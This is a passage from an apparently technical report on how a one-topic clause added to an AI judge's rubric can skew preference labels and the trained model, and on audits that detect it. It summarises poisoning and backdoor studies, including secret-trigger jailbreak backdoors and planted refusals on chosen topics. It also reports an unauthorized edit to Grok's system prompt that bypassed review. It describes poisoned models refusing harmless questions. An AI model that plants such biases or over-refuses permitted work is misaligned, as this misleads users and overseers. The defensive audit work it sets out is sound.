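Consensus among judges can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the word "useful" leaves open whether a bare referral is a useful answer to a dose question. Two of five judges think it is and three think it isn't, so four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree. An editor who sees the split writes the dose clause, which counts a bare referral as useful, and now all ten pairs agree. If the annotators thought that a bare referral was not useful, the share of judges who match them has fallen from 60% to zero. The opposite clause would have raised consensus by the same amount, but it would have raised that share to 100%.

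If the editor picked the experts' reading for some criteria and missed it for others, the effects would roughly cancel, which would fit the SummEval result. Han and Kim can't confirm that this happened. They also cite earlier work in which judges agreed with one another about qualities that human annotators gave little weight. Defining such a quality more precisely would raise consensus without improving accuracy.

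Either way, an ambiguous criterion sometimes leaves a decision unmade, and a "clarification" makes it. The editor needs to base that decision on something other than the judges' confusion, such as a policy or a few labels from people whose opinion counts. If the judges disagree less after the change, that shows only that the new sentence is clear, as the dose clause was, and not that the decision is right.

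### An unauthorized rule in Grok's prompt

Documented cases of someone slipping a rule about one topic into a working system are rare. In one case, from May 2025, someone added such a rule to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to users in public on the social network X. Its system prompt is the set of standing instructions it receives with each request, not a judge rubric.

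VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI as saying that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made an unauthorized modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change violated its internal policies and core values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted the change had circumvented its existing code review process for prompts. The case shows that someone can get around a review, but not how well the reviewers would have read the text. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that the company did not say who was responsible. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized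 modification for an incident that February.

Users noticed because the topic kept appearing in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a shortstop's statistics during the hours when Grok was repeatedly bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Another user asked it to confirm a pitcher's salary and got an explanation of the same subject, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them.

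People noticed the rule because it affected Grok's answers on unrelated topics. If Grok had kept the response to questions about South African politics, far fewer people would have seen it, and some of them might have taken it for the model's ordinary view. A judge that applied a clause only to the clause's own topic would be even harder to catch, because preference labels go into a training file rather than onto a public website.

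xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone can read them and comment on changes. That would probably have exposed this rule quickly, since an order to give a set response on one political topic looks bad to almost everyone. It would help less with the dose clause, which most readers would pass over.

### Questions to ask about a proposed clause

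A reviewer can do better than the readers in the blind comparison by looking for bias on purpose. It helps to have something to compare the proposed clause with, so here is a version of the dose clause that responds to the same worry but limits the answer on both sides:

> When someone asks how much of a medicine to take, prefer a response that gives the standard dose, names the facts that could change it, and suggests asking a pharmacist if those facts are unknown. An answer that gives only a number or only a referral is incomplete.

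**Which requests does it cover?** The quickest way to find out is to write down ten requests near the edge of the topic and mark the ones that meet the condition. "Questions about medicine doses" covers the paracetamol question, but it also covers a student's question about the dose used in a published trial and a novelist's question about how much morphine a field surgeon carried in 1916. Referring either of them to a pharmacist would make no sense. The two-sided version excludes both because it applies only when someone asks how much to take. It still leaves unclear whether caffeine and vitamins count, which the author could settle by naming them.

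**Why does the general rule fail there?** The example rubric already favours the more useful response, provided that it doesn't enable harm. If one response gives a dangerous number and the other refers the user to a pharmacist, that condition already favours the referral. The dose clause is needed only where a bare referral should beat a correct dose with suitable warnings, and its author would have to argue for that directly. The two-sided version is easier to justify, because a bare number looks useful and a judge can easily overlook the harm from an exception that the response never mentions. The reviewer should still ask for a pair of responses that the current rubric judges wrongly. If there isn't one, the clause adds a risk of misapplication without correcting any error.

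Finding what a clause leaves out requires someone to argue the other side. A person who is not told a dose at eleven at night, when the pharmacy is shut, may guess or take what a relative takes. The dose clause ignores that risk, while the two-sided version gives it as much weight as the danger of a number without context. Comparing the clause with the old rubric also helps, because any criterion that has vanished or changed direction needs a reason. The intent rule would have failed this check because it penalizes redirection, which the original text credits.

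One way to check a clause is to ask whether a comparable topic would get the same rule. Household wiring, like medicine dosing, is risky, the right answer depends on details the user may not mention, and a professional is available. Yet few people would accept "For questions about household wiring, treat a referral to an electrician as a complete answer" when the user wants to know which breaker to switch off before changing a light fitting. It is fair to say that medicines are different because bodies vary so much, but that supports naming the facts that vary, as the two-sided version of the dose clause does. The same approach works quite well for wiring, where an answer would give the standard procedure, say what could change it, and suggest an electrician if the user can't tell whether it applies. A clause that sounds sensible only for its own topic isn't necessarily wrong, as the rule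 about self-harm methods in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards shows, but whoever wrote it should be able to say what makes the topic special.

**Which policy supports it?** The reviewer should ask for the exact sentence and any examples attached to it, since "our policy on medical advice" isn't specific enough. A proposer could support the dose clause by quoting the Model Spec's line about recommending qualified help, but the examples in the same section count against that clause and support the two-sided version. If no policy covers the point, the clause adds new policy, and whoever is responsible for policy should approve it. This matters most for edits described as clarifications, since they tend to go to whoever maintains the rubric instead.

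**Which verdicts should change, and which should stay?** The proposer writes out a few pairs with the label each should get, before anyone runs the judge. For the two clauses, the expected winners look like this:

| Request | The two responses | General criterion | Dose clause | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's daily maximum of paracetamol | The maximum with warnings, or a bare referral | The maximum with warnings | Probably the referral | The maximum with warnings |
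| A child's dose, with no weight given | One number, or the label's doses by weight and a referral | Could go either way | Doses by weight | Doses by weight |
| Ibuprofen for someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner | The usual dose only, or a warning about bleeding and a referral | The warning | The warning | The warning |
| The dose used in a published trial | The figure, or a bare referral | The figure | Probably the referral | The figure |

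An author who wants the dose clause accepted, whether in good faith or not, will most likely offer the child's dose or the warfarin question as an example. The clause and its two-sided version both label these correctly. They differ only on the other two rows, where the verdict should not have changed. A reviewer who asks only for examples where the verdict should change may never see those rows, so it helps if the reviewer writes a few like them without the author's help.

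Once the expected labels are on paper, the reviewer can compare them with the ones the judge actually assigns.

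## What biased labels on one topic do to the trained model

Wrong labels in a training set affect what the model learns, whereas in a benchmark they only lower a score. If the medicine-dose clause passes review, it may change little more than 1% of the labels in a training run. Even that small share can matter, because nearly all the changes concern one topic and favour the same kind of answer.

### From labels to behaviour

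Developers have two common ways to train on preference labels. The older one starts with a reward model, another name for the preference model in Constitutional AI. The difference between its scores for two responses determines how likely one is to beat the other. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, give the usual formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

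Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labels as well as possible. The reinforcement learning that follows includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its size depends on a constant, β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the same formula, but its "score" for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began.

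With enough data and training, both methods would ideally reach the same result:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(m ÷ β)

Here m is the log-odds in the labels, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses. It is zero when A wins half the time, positive when A wins more often, and negative when A wins less often.

### The dose clause in a training set

Take a training set of 20,000 pairs in which 2%, or 400, concern medicine doses. In the margin model, the cautious response won 31% of such pairs under the old rubric and 93% with a strong clause. That is about 123 wins before the edit and 373 after it, so 250 labels flip, or 1.2% of the whole set. For the cautious response on this topic:

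m before = ln(0.31 ÷ 0.69) ≈ −0.8

m after = ln(0.93 ÷ 0.07) ≈ +2.6

Training now favours the kind of answer it used to discourage, and the new preference is about three times as strong as the old one.

If 250 labels were flipped at random across the whole set, only about five would be on dose questions. The cautious response would win 31.5% of the dose-question pairs instead of 31%, and m would hardly change. People who expect training to tolerate a few wrong labels are usually thinking of random errors like these.

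The calculation assumes that the model can learn one preference for dose questions and another for everything else. If it could learn only one general preference for or against caution, and every pair in the set offered the same choice, the cautious response's overall share would rise from 31% to about 32%, and m from −0.80 to −0.74. A real model falls somewhere between these extremes. Because it reads the request before it answers, it can probably keep the topics apart fairly well, but the separation isn't guaranteed to be complete.

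Training may also stop well short of the ideal result. Ding and colleagues trained on 32 pairs per update and went through the data once. With 20,000 pairs, that would give 625 updates, which would average less than one dose question each. The model might therefore learn a much weaker preference than the one in the labels. But the labels favour the cautious response by 373 to 27, so even a short run should push the model in that direction.

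### Models trained on labels from a rewritten rubric

Ding and colleagues tested how biased labels affect trained models, although they rewrote whole rubrics rather than a single clause. For Ultra-Real and Anthropic-SafeRLHF, they took 20,000 pairs from each domain and had the judge label them under both the original rubric and the one their search had found. They then used DPO to train one copy of a model on each set of labels, so the copies' training data differed only in which response was marked as the winner. For harmlessness, they started from uncensored models, because existing safety training could have masked the effect of the labels.

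Each copy then wrote four responses to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain. An independent reward model picked the best response from each copy, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two copies' selected responses. If the rubric had made no difference, the copy trained on biased labels would have won about 50% of the comparisons. The table gives its win rate for the larger of the two model sizes.

| Domain of training pairs | Domain of test prompts | Ultra-Real | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
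|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so the choice of prompts can't plausibly explain these losses. This standard error doesn't include differences between training runs, which can also affect the results.

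The choice of evaluator is a more serious concern. DeepSeek-V3's instructions for comparing helpfulness repeat the original rubric's list of criteria, including depth, creativity and level of detail, so a copy trained on labels from that rubric has an advantage. The Ultra-Real figures therefore partly reflect the other copy's move away from the original rubric, which isn't quite the same as being worse. But the independent reward models, which don't follow a written rubric, produced similar results on target prompts, with win rates of around 40%. The copies trained on biased labels were also often no better than the model before this training, while those trained on the original labels improved.

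The losses on benchmark prompts occurred even though the judge's benchmark agreement had risen slightly under both found rubrics. This is possible because agreement measures how many labels are right and ignores what the winning responses have in common. Suppose a new rubric flips 100 of 1,000 benchmark labels, always in favour of the shorter response, and that 50 of the flips correct an error while 50 introduce one. Agreement stays the same, but short responses now have 100 more wins, and a model trained on the labels will learn to write shorter answers. Ding and colleagues explain the result similarly, arguing that two sets of labels can match the reference equally often and still lead a model to learn different preferences.

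Every win rate in the table comes from a domain that was also in the training data, so the benchmark losses don't show that a bias learned in one domain spreads to another. They suggest that the rewritten rubrics also changed the benchmark labels, in a way the models could learn. The dose clause would leave nearly all labels on other topics unchanged, so its effect should be more confined to its topic than the effect of these rewrites was to the target domain.

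Training on both domains didn't reliably help, and for harmlessness it lowered the win rate on benchmark prompts from 33.7% to 23.9%. The judge had used the same biased rubric to label both halves of the mixture, so this wasn't a test of adding good data. The mixture also had twice as many pairs, which gave the model twice as many updates in which to learn the bias.

In one published example, a user asks a technical question and wants a short answer, and the model trained on biased labels replies with a single token where a brief explanation would have been more useful. In the harmlessness example, the model refuses harmless questions or gives very short replies. These are illustrative cases the researchers chose, so they don't show how common such replies were. They do suggest how a mild-sounding preference can grow during training. The judge only had to choose the shorter of two existing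 answers, but the trained model writes its own, which can be shorter than either.

### Studies that altered data on one topic

None of the studies discussed here trained a model on labels from a rubric with one narrow clause added, but several altered training data on a single topic by other means. However, *PoisonBench* (2024) notes that most work on tampered training data has studied supervised examples, in which the model learns to copy a given answer, rather than preference labels.

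Entezami and Naseh's experiment is the closest match because they reversed preference labels. They imagined a training platform that secretly swaps the preferred and rejected responses when a pair concerns hate speech. They used 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, and a classifier marked a quarter of them as about hate speech. They reversed 25% to 100% of the labels on those pairs, or about 6% to 25% of all labels.

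The reward models' overall accuracy fell surprisingly little. Reversing half the on-topic labels makes them no better than chance, yet the accuracy of a reward model based on GPT-2 fell only from 66.7% to 66.0%. Reversing all of them lowered it to 63.4%. The accuracy of a reward model based on the smaller DistilBERT fell more, from 65.7% to 59.1%. Dilution can evidently hide a bias in a reward model's test score as well as in a judge's agreement.

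The researchers then used these reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Even when they had reversed only a quarter of the on-topic labels, a clean reward model gave the trained models' responses noticeably different scores. The shift was clearest when they had reversed all the labels, but it didn't follow the same pattern in every model, and the largest one mainly produced poorer text. The test prompts related to the targeted topic, so the experiment shows that reversed labels on one topic can change behaviour on that topic, but it doesn't show whether behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

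In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used supervised examples to train models to refuse harmless questions on a chosen topic, an attack they call Subversive Alignment Injection. When these refusals made up 12% of the training data, four models refused, on average, 88% to 91% of questions on the chosen topics but only about 2% of unrelated ones. The models' scores on a general helpfulness test were similar to those of unaltered models, or better.

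Narrowing the topic greatly reduced the amount of data needed. On broad subjects, such as a political party or a profession, 2% of the data produced a refusal rate of 68% in Llama2-7B. When the target was only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, 0.2% of the data, or about 20 examples in a set of 10,000, produced a rate of 73%. A few examples can cover most of a narrow subject, but a broad one comes up in many contexts, and the model has to learn to refuse in each of them.

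This suggests that 250 flipped labels on medicine doses could be plenty, but the comparison has limits. A supervised refusal contains the exact text the model should produce, while a preference label only marks which of two responses is better. The main experiments also made 100 passes over the data, compared with one for Ding and colleagues, and a model can learn a great deal from 20 examples repeated that often.

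An older study gives a reason to expect a weaker effect from preference labels. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest labeller who marks harmful responses as better when the prompt contains a secret word. When they altered 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the word dropped from 73% to about 43%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall. But the assistant became harmful in response to the word only when they altered about 5% of the data, or 3% when they altered only conversations about murder.

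Concentrating on one topic therefore reduced the share needed by two-fifths for the assistant, but made no consistent difference for the reward model. There, the topic-limited version was weaker at 0.5% and stronger at 3%.

The dose clause changes 1.2% of labels, which is more than the share that misled the reward model but less than the share that changed the assistant. If those thresholds applied here, a reward model would learn to favour referrals on dose questions, but the assistant might not change much. They probably don't apply, because the assistant in that experiment had to do something most of its training discouraged, and only after an arbitrary word. Assistants already refer people to pharmacists fairly often.

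Al Mamun and colleagues provide a way to put numbers on that difference. They derive the smallest change to a model, measured by the same divergence that the penalty in reinforcement learning uses, that raises the probability of refusing from p to α:

smallest change = α ln(α ÷ p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α) ÷ (1 − p))

The formula works for any kind of response. If the assistant already answers 20% of dose questions with a bare referral, raising that to 90% takes a change of at least 1.1. If it gives some other kind of answer only once in a thousand times, raising that to 90% takes at least 5.9. A clause that favours caution is therefore probably easier to learn than one that favours something unusual, and the penalty does less to prevent it.

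### Clean labels on the same topic

A training set often combines labels from several sources, and some may cover medicine doses without using the new rubric. Suppose a team adds 400 such pairs, in which the cautious response wins 31% of the time, to the 400 biased ones. The cautious response then wins 62% of the 800 pairs, so the labels still favour it. The team would need about 900 clean pairs to lower its win rate to 50%, and even 4,000 would only lower it to 37%. Relabelling the 400 biased pairs under the old rubric would return the win rate to 31%.

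None of these studies added clean on-topic preference labels to a fixed number of biased ones. Entezami and Naseh varied the share of clean labels on the topic, but only by reversing more or fewer labels in a fixed set of pairs. The nearest evidence comes from Al Mamun and colleagues, who took a model trained to refuse and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary examples about cricket. Refusals became less common, but after 150 passes the model still refused 19% to 27% of questions on the original topics.

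They also built a medical assistant from a model trained on data in which 1% of the examples were refusals aimed at South Asian patients. After further training on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, it still refused 23% of questions from those patients, while refusals for other groups remained rare. In both cases the later data was clean, but the researchers had not selected it to correct the bias. A few hundred good labels on the topic might reduce the bias much more.

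### Spread to related topics

There is some evidence on whether the bias spreads beyond the targeted topic, most of it from unrelated topics. The 2% refusal rate that Al Mamun and colleagues measured is reassuring, but their training data taught the model where the topic ended by including answered versions of the refused questions, with another group in place of the targeted one. In a different set-up, ten participants trained one model together, and two of them supplied biased data. That model refused 95% of questions on the targeted topic and 13% of matching questions on other topics. Rando and Tramèr report that their attack on murder prompts had only a limited effect on other harmful topics.

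A model can also learn a condition that is harder to define than a topic. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered preference data for requests that were both violent and angry in tone, then trained a model on it with DPO. The harmful behaviour also appeared with angry phrasings that were not in the training data, while responses to ordinary prompts largely kept their quality. Bias from the dose clause would therefore probably reach dose questions in wordings the judge never labelled.

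Neighbouring topics are harder to predict. If the training set has many questions about vitamin supplements and the judge labels them as before, those labels will help to preserve the old preference. Questions about a pet's tablets may appear only a handful of times in 20,000 pairs, so the model may well treat them like questions about a person's medicine. None of these studies measured how spread varied with the closeness of the topics, so the 2% figure for unrelated questions is a poor guide to what would happen on neighbouring ones.

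### The strength of regularization

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a form of regularization, and β sets its strength. Suppose the starting model gives a cautious answer to 20% of dose questions and a compliant one to the rest. The formula for the ideal result gives these shares of cautious answers after training:

| β | Trained on the old labels | Trained on the new labels |
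|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 98% |
| 0.1 | Below 0.1% | Above 99.9% |

Ding and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 in every run. At that value the penalty would do almost nothing to stop the reversal, and the length of training would be the practical limit. Rando and Tramèr adjusted their penalty to prevent garbled output but didn't report how its strength affected the attack. When they altered 3% of the data without restricting the changes to one topic, the attack failed after one pass of reinforcement learning and succeeded after two, although it remained weaker than with 5%.

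A large β would reduce the damage from the dose clause, but it would also limit the effect of correct labels. In the top row of the table, the new labels raise the share of cautious answers by only 10 points, and the old labels lower it by only 2. A team that relied on the penalty to contain a bad clause would lose much of the benefit of correct labels on every other topic.

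## Tests that reveal a shift confined to one topic

A reviewer can tell which requests to test by reading the condition in a topic-conditional clause. For the medicine-dose clause, the reviewer can search past requests for dose questions, or write some, and collect two responses to each, without needing to know the right answers yet.

The two responses in each pair have to differ in the behaviour the clause addresses. One should give the dose with suitable warnings, and the other should only refer the user to a pharmacist. Including related requests, such as questions about vitamins or a pet's tablets, also helps because the judge may apply the clause to them too.

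A condition is harder to test when it concerns a feature of the request other than its subject. For example, the clause "If the user gives no reason for asking, prefer the response that asks for one" applies to questions about doses, door locks, tax and weedkiller. Few datasets record whether users gave a reason, so a test that sorts pairs by subject can miss the shift completely. The reviewer can still write test pairs by taking one request, adding a reason to a copy, and keeping the same two responses. If the new rubric changes the label only on the version without a reason, the clause is almost certainly responsible.

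### Listing the flips

The simplest test is to run the judge on the same pairs under the old and new rubrics and list every pair whose label differs. Each entry should contain the request, both responses, both labels, the judge's explanations and any reference label. This is a basic form of the case-level auditing that Ding and colleagues recommend.

In the earlier example, the dose clause lowered agreement on a 1,000-pair benchmark from 73.0% to 71.8%, which could pass for chance. The flip list shows 12 flips, all away from the reference. If flips were equally likely to help or hurt, the probability of 12 going the same way would be:

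p = 2 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0005

This is a sign test. It excludes the 988 pairs whose labels stayed the same, which is why it detects a change that doesn't show in the two totals. It needs at least six flips to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since five flips in the same direction give a p of 0.06.

A real edit might also reword some general criteria. Suppose that rewording flips 49 of the other 980 pairs (5%), about evenly in both directions. The list now has 37 flips away from the reference and 24 towards it, and p rises to about 0.1. The sign test no longer detects the dose clause's effect, even though that effect hasn't changed.

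A reviewer who reads the whole list may still notice the pattern, though probably not from any single entry. With the rubric that Ding and colleagues found, the judge's preference on the question about cheating at games switched from the response with an explanation to the bare denial. The reason given was that the denial was "more minimal in terms of engagement with the premise". That reason is defensible for one label, but if it appeared in 20 of 60 explanations, a reviewer would want to know which sentence in the rubric had prompted it.

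A flip list is cheap to produce. Han and Kim paid US$236.69 at batch prices for 129,770 requests to a panel that included large and small judge models, or about 0.18 cents per request. At that rate, two runs over 1,000 pairs would cost less than $4. Comparing long responses and asking for explanations would cost more, but probably not enough to matter.

The list's main weakness is that it contains only changes, so it omits any pair that both the old and new rubrics mislabel. It also omits any topic missing from the test pairs.

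### Flip rates by topic

Sorting the flips by topic reveals the shift that the sign test missed. In the messier example, 12 of 20 pairs flipped on dose questions, compared with 49 of 980 on everything else. If dose questions had the same 5% background rate, the chance of 12 or more flips among 20 pairs would be about two in a hundred billion.

The reviewer already knows to check dose questions. The team can screen many topics at once to catch a clause that affects unexpected ones, but some unaffected topics will have high flip rates by chance. Suppose the team screens 200 topics with 20 pairs each, the background flip rate is 5%, and the team investigates any topic with at least 7 flips. Each unaffected topic has about a 0.003% chance of reaching 7 flips, so the chance of any false alarm among 200 is about 0.7%. A topic on which the edit flips 60% of pairs will reach 7 about 99% of the time.

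Detecting a weaker shift takes more pairs. The table gives the chance of detecting the 60% flip rate and two smaller ones from the margin model when the chance of any false alarm is kept below 1%.

| Pairs per topic | Flips needed to investigate | Catches a 60% flip rate | Catches a 38% flip rate | Catches a 19% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 99% | 69% | 7% |
| 50 | 11 | Above 99.9% | 99% | 35% |
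| 100 | 16 | Above 99.9% | Above 99.9% | 81% |

Twenty pairs per topic are therefore enough to detect a strong clause but will rarely detect a weak one. Running the old and new rubrics on 200 topics with 20 pairs each takes 8,000 calls and costs about $15 at Han and Kim's average price. With 100 pairs per topic, it takes 40,000 calls and costs about $73. Collecting the pairs is likely to take more effort than judging them.

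These figures assume that every pair offers a choice between a referral and a dose. If half of the dose pairs contain two referrals or two doses, the clause has little effect on those pairs, and a 60% flip rate falls to 30%. A test with 20 pairs would then detect the shift only 39% of the time. Overly broad topics also dilute the flip rate. If a screen treats "health" as one topic, only two of its 20 health pairs may be dose questions, so even if both flip, the topic is unlikely to reach the threshold.

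The 5% background rate is also an assumption and can be badly wrong. In *PReMISE*, DeepSeek-V3 compared each of 500 pairs five times at a setting that allows random variation, and a pair counted as flipped if any run differed from the majority. With rubrics the researchers had derived from each dataset, the flip rate was 10.9% on Anthropic's hh-rlhf and 41.2% on expert requests from Chatbot Arena.

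Those figures are higher than the flip rate between two runs. If one of the five runs differs, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, and if two differ, 6 do. Two runs would therefore disagree on about 4% to 7% of the hh-rlhf pairs and 16% to 25% of the expert pairs. With a background rate of only 15%, a threshold of 7 would produce four or five false alarms among 200 topics. Raising the threshold to 11 brings the chance of any false alarm back below 1%, but the screen then detects a 60% flip rate only about 76% of the time.

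The team should therefore measure the background for each topic. Repeating the old rubric measures the judge's random variation. A harmless rewording of the old rubric is a better control, because a judge that gives identical labels on every repeat may still react to new wording. Han and Kim found that merely presenting a rubric as a list of sub-criteria lowered agreement between judges on news summaries from 0.577 to 0.556 (Krippendorff's alpha).

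A series of small edits can also go undetected. Suppose four successive edits each flip a different 15% of the labels on a topic, all towards caution. With 20 pairs, a threshold of 7 and no background flips, the team has only about a 2% chance of noticing each edit, but together the edits change 60% of the labels. Comparing each new rubric with a fixed older version, as well as with the current one, would catch the cumulative shift.

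### Removing one clause at a time

Once a topic stands out, the team can look for the part of the edit that caused the shift by deleting each changed sentence in turn, leaving the others in place, and rerunning the judge on that topic. If deleting a sentence makes the labels return to what they were before the edit, that sentence is probably the cause.

In the earlier example, a rule against padding offset the damage from the dose clause. Removing only the dose clause would restore agreement on dose questions from 15% to 75% and keep the padding rule's corrections, raising overall agreement from 73.0% to 74.2%. Without this test, the team would have to accept or reject the whole edit.

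Removing one sentence at a time can fail to show which sentences matter when two of them have the same effect. Suppose the edit also adds a rule that the judge should be wary of any response that names a quantity of a drug. Deleting either this rule or the dose clause might then change little, because the one that remains still favours the referral. The reviewer could wrongly conclude that neither sentence matters. Adding each sentence by itself to the old rubric would reveal the effect of each.

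With five changed sentences, removing each in turn takes 100 calls on 20 dose pairs. Testing all 32 combinations takes 640 calls, which still cost only a dollar or two. But each additional changed sentence doubles the number of combinations, and a complete rewrite has no clear list of sentences to put back.

Deleting a clause also changes the rubric's length and layout, which can affect labels by itself. The team can account for this with a matched control like Han and Kim's, replacing the dose clause with a harmless sentence of similar length. If the flips disappear, the clause's content caused them.

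Running this test on the harmful SafeRLHF-RMB rubric would show how much of its 27.9-point loss came from its rule about the user's intent.

### Having people label the flipped pairs

None of these tests can determine whether the new labels are worse. A good clause about self-harm may flip most of the labels on its topic because the old rubric got them wrong. Someone has to decide which response is better, but only for the pairs that flipped:

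change in agreement = (flips towards the reference − flips away from it) ÷ all pairs

Pairs with unchanged labels don't affect the change in agreement. In the messier example, people would therefore need to label 61 pairs instead of 1,000 to find the exact change, and only 12 to answer the question about doses.

The labellers should see the request and both responses, in random order, without knowing which rubric produced which label. They should also come from the group whose judgment serves as the reference. If the team trusts pharmacists on dose questions, a general labeller's preference for the longer answer isn't much help.

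Twelve labels may not be enough, because people disagree too. Suppose the old label is right for all 12 pairs, but a labeller picks the better response only 80% of the time. At least 10 of the 12 verdicts must favour the old labels to give a p-value below 0.05, and that would happen only 56% of the time. With 40 flipped pairs, the verdicts would favour the old labels at p < 0.05 about 98% of the time. If the clause flips 60% of dose pairs, the team needs around 67 of them to get 40 flips. Having several people label each pair would also help.

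Han and Kim similarly advise that disagreement among judges can show which criteria are ambiguous, but that a few human labels or the annotators' guidelines should settle what those criteria mean.

*PReMISE* uses human preferences more systematically. It checks whether a rubric's criteria are well formed, whether judges apply them consistently, whether they help predict human preferences, and whether a response can score high while violating a criterion's purpose. In the first check, three models judge whether each criterion has a clear scope. A reviewer could use this check to find conditions with vague boundaries, but the dose clause might pass because its topic sounds clear enough.

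For a topic-conditional clause, the most useful step in *PReMISE* is how it selects criteria. A judge scores the response that people preferred and the one they rejected on each criterion, and *PReMISE* keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs to which the criterion applies. This selection raised judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats.

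The selection step works for a narrow clause because it compares only applicable pairs. In the original dose example, the reference favours the informative response in 19 of 20 such pairs. The dose clause favours the referral, so it agrees with the reference in only one pair, and the selection step would drop it. If the comparison were averaged over all 1,000 pairs, those 19 disagreements would barely affect the result.

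*PReMISE* can also write the kind of clause that needs checking. One of its repair methods edits criteria to make them harder to exploit. These edits can limit when a criterion applies or instruct judges not to reward certain content. The method accepts an edit if fewer exploits succeed and agreement among the judges doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance. The acceptance rule doesn't include accuracy on human preferences. In the cautious version of this repair, average accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 64.9%, which is reassuring about the rubric as a whole but is weak evidence about any one topic.

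Human preferences shouldn't decide every rule. *PReMISE* excludes safety rules that are meant to override them. If a company decides that its assistant must never give doses to children, labellers' preference for a response with the dose isn't evidence against the clause. The flipped pairs should then go to the people responsible for the policy, who can check whether the clause affects the requests they had in mind.

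### When the affected requests have no topic label

A screen by subject can miss a clause whose condition occurs across many topics, such as the one about users who give no reason. Suppose that 2% of requests in the 4,000-pair screen meet that condition, spread evenly across the 200 topics, and that the clause flips 60% of them. That adds 48 flips to about 196 background flips. The average topic goes from 1 flip in 20 pairs to about 1.2, so no topic stands out.

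The direction of the flips can still reveal that something is wrong. If the clause favours responses that ask a question, and the background flips split evenly, 146 flips favour the response with the question and 98 favour the other one, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. This test needs no reference labels, but someone has to mark which response asks a question. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits of models, uses a language model for this sort of marking. For each pair and trait, the model can select either response, both or neither. A reviewer could have it mark which response is more cautious, shorter or more apologetic, and count how the flips divide on each trait.

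A team can also infer the rule from the labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives a model labelled pairs and asks it to propose principles that would explain the labels. The method groups similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the labels, and returns a short list. In one test, the labels followed three invented rules, including a preference for cats over dogs, with 10 pairs for each rule. The recovered principles often closely matched the invented rules.

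By default, however, the method discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. A principle about medicine doses would be relevant to only 2% of the benchmark, so it would be discarded. The reviewer should therefore run the method on the flipped pairs alone, with their new labels. If 12 of the 61 flips concern doses, the principle is relevant to about 20% of them and can pass the filter. Sixty-one pairs is a small sample, but Findeis and colleagues ran the method on subsets of 30 and 80 pairs to find out why two groups of people had unusual preferences.

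The resulting principle is a hypothesis about what caused the flips. Findeis and colleagues note that several sets of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and that their method can't show which the labellers used. Bare referrals are usually shorter than answers with doses and warnings, so "prefer the shorter response" might explain the 12 flips as well as "prefer the referral". The reviewer can distinguish between these explanations by writing a few pairs in which the referral is longer.

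The meaning of a recovered principle also depends on the model that reads it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same lists of principles in two ways. Either a language model read the whole list and chose a response, or each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of labels. When two different models both found a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model. Clifford and colleagues suggest sending pairs with unstable labels to people for review, which would also be a sensible way to choose which flips to review from a long list.

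Another approach searches for the affected group directly. Researchers call this slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a group of examples that is as coherent as possible and on which a model's average error is higher than its overall error by a set margin. For a rubric edit, the flip rate can take the place of the error:

flip rate in the group > overall flip rate + margin

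This version needs neither reference labels nor a list of topics. *BehaviorBox* (2025) makes a similar change. It is often difficult to decide whether a single model's generated text is "incorrect", so *BehaviorBox* looks for groups of text on which two language models perform differently. A reviewer would compare one judge under two rubrics instead, but the task is much the same.

Coherent groups of failures are easier to understand. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for image classifiers, favours small groups that each contain one kind of failure over a large group that contains them all. With the same preference, flips caused by the dose clause might appear as separate groups about children's medicines, painkillers and drug interactions. Each group would be easy to name, but a reviewer might not realize that the clause had caused all three.

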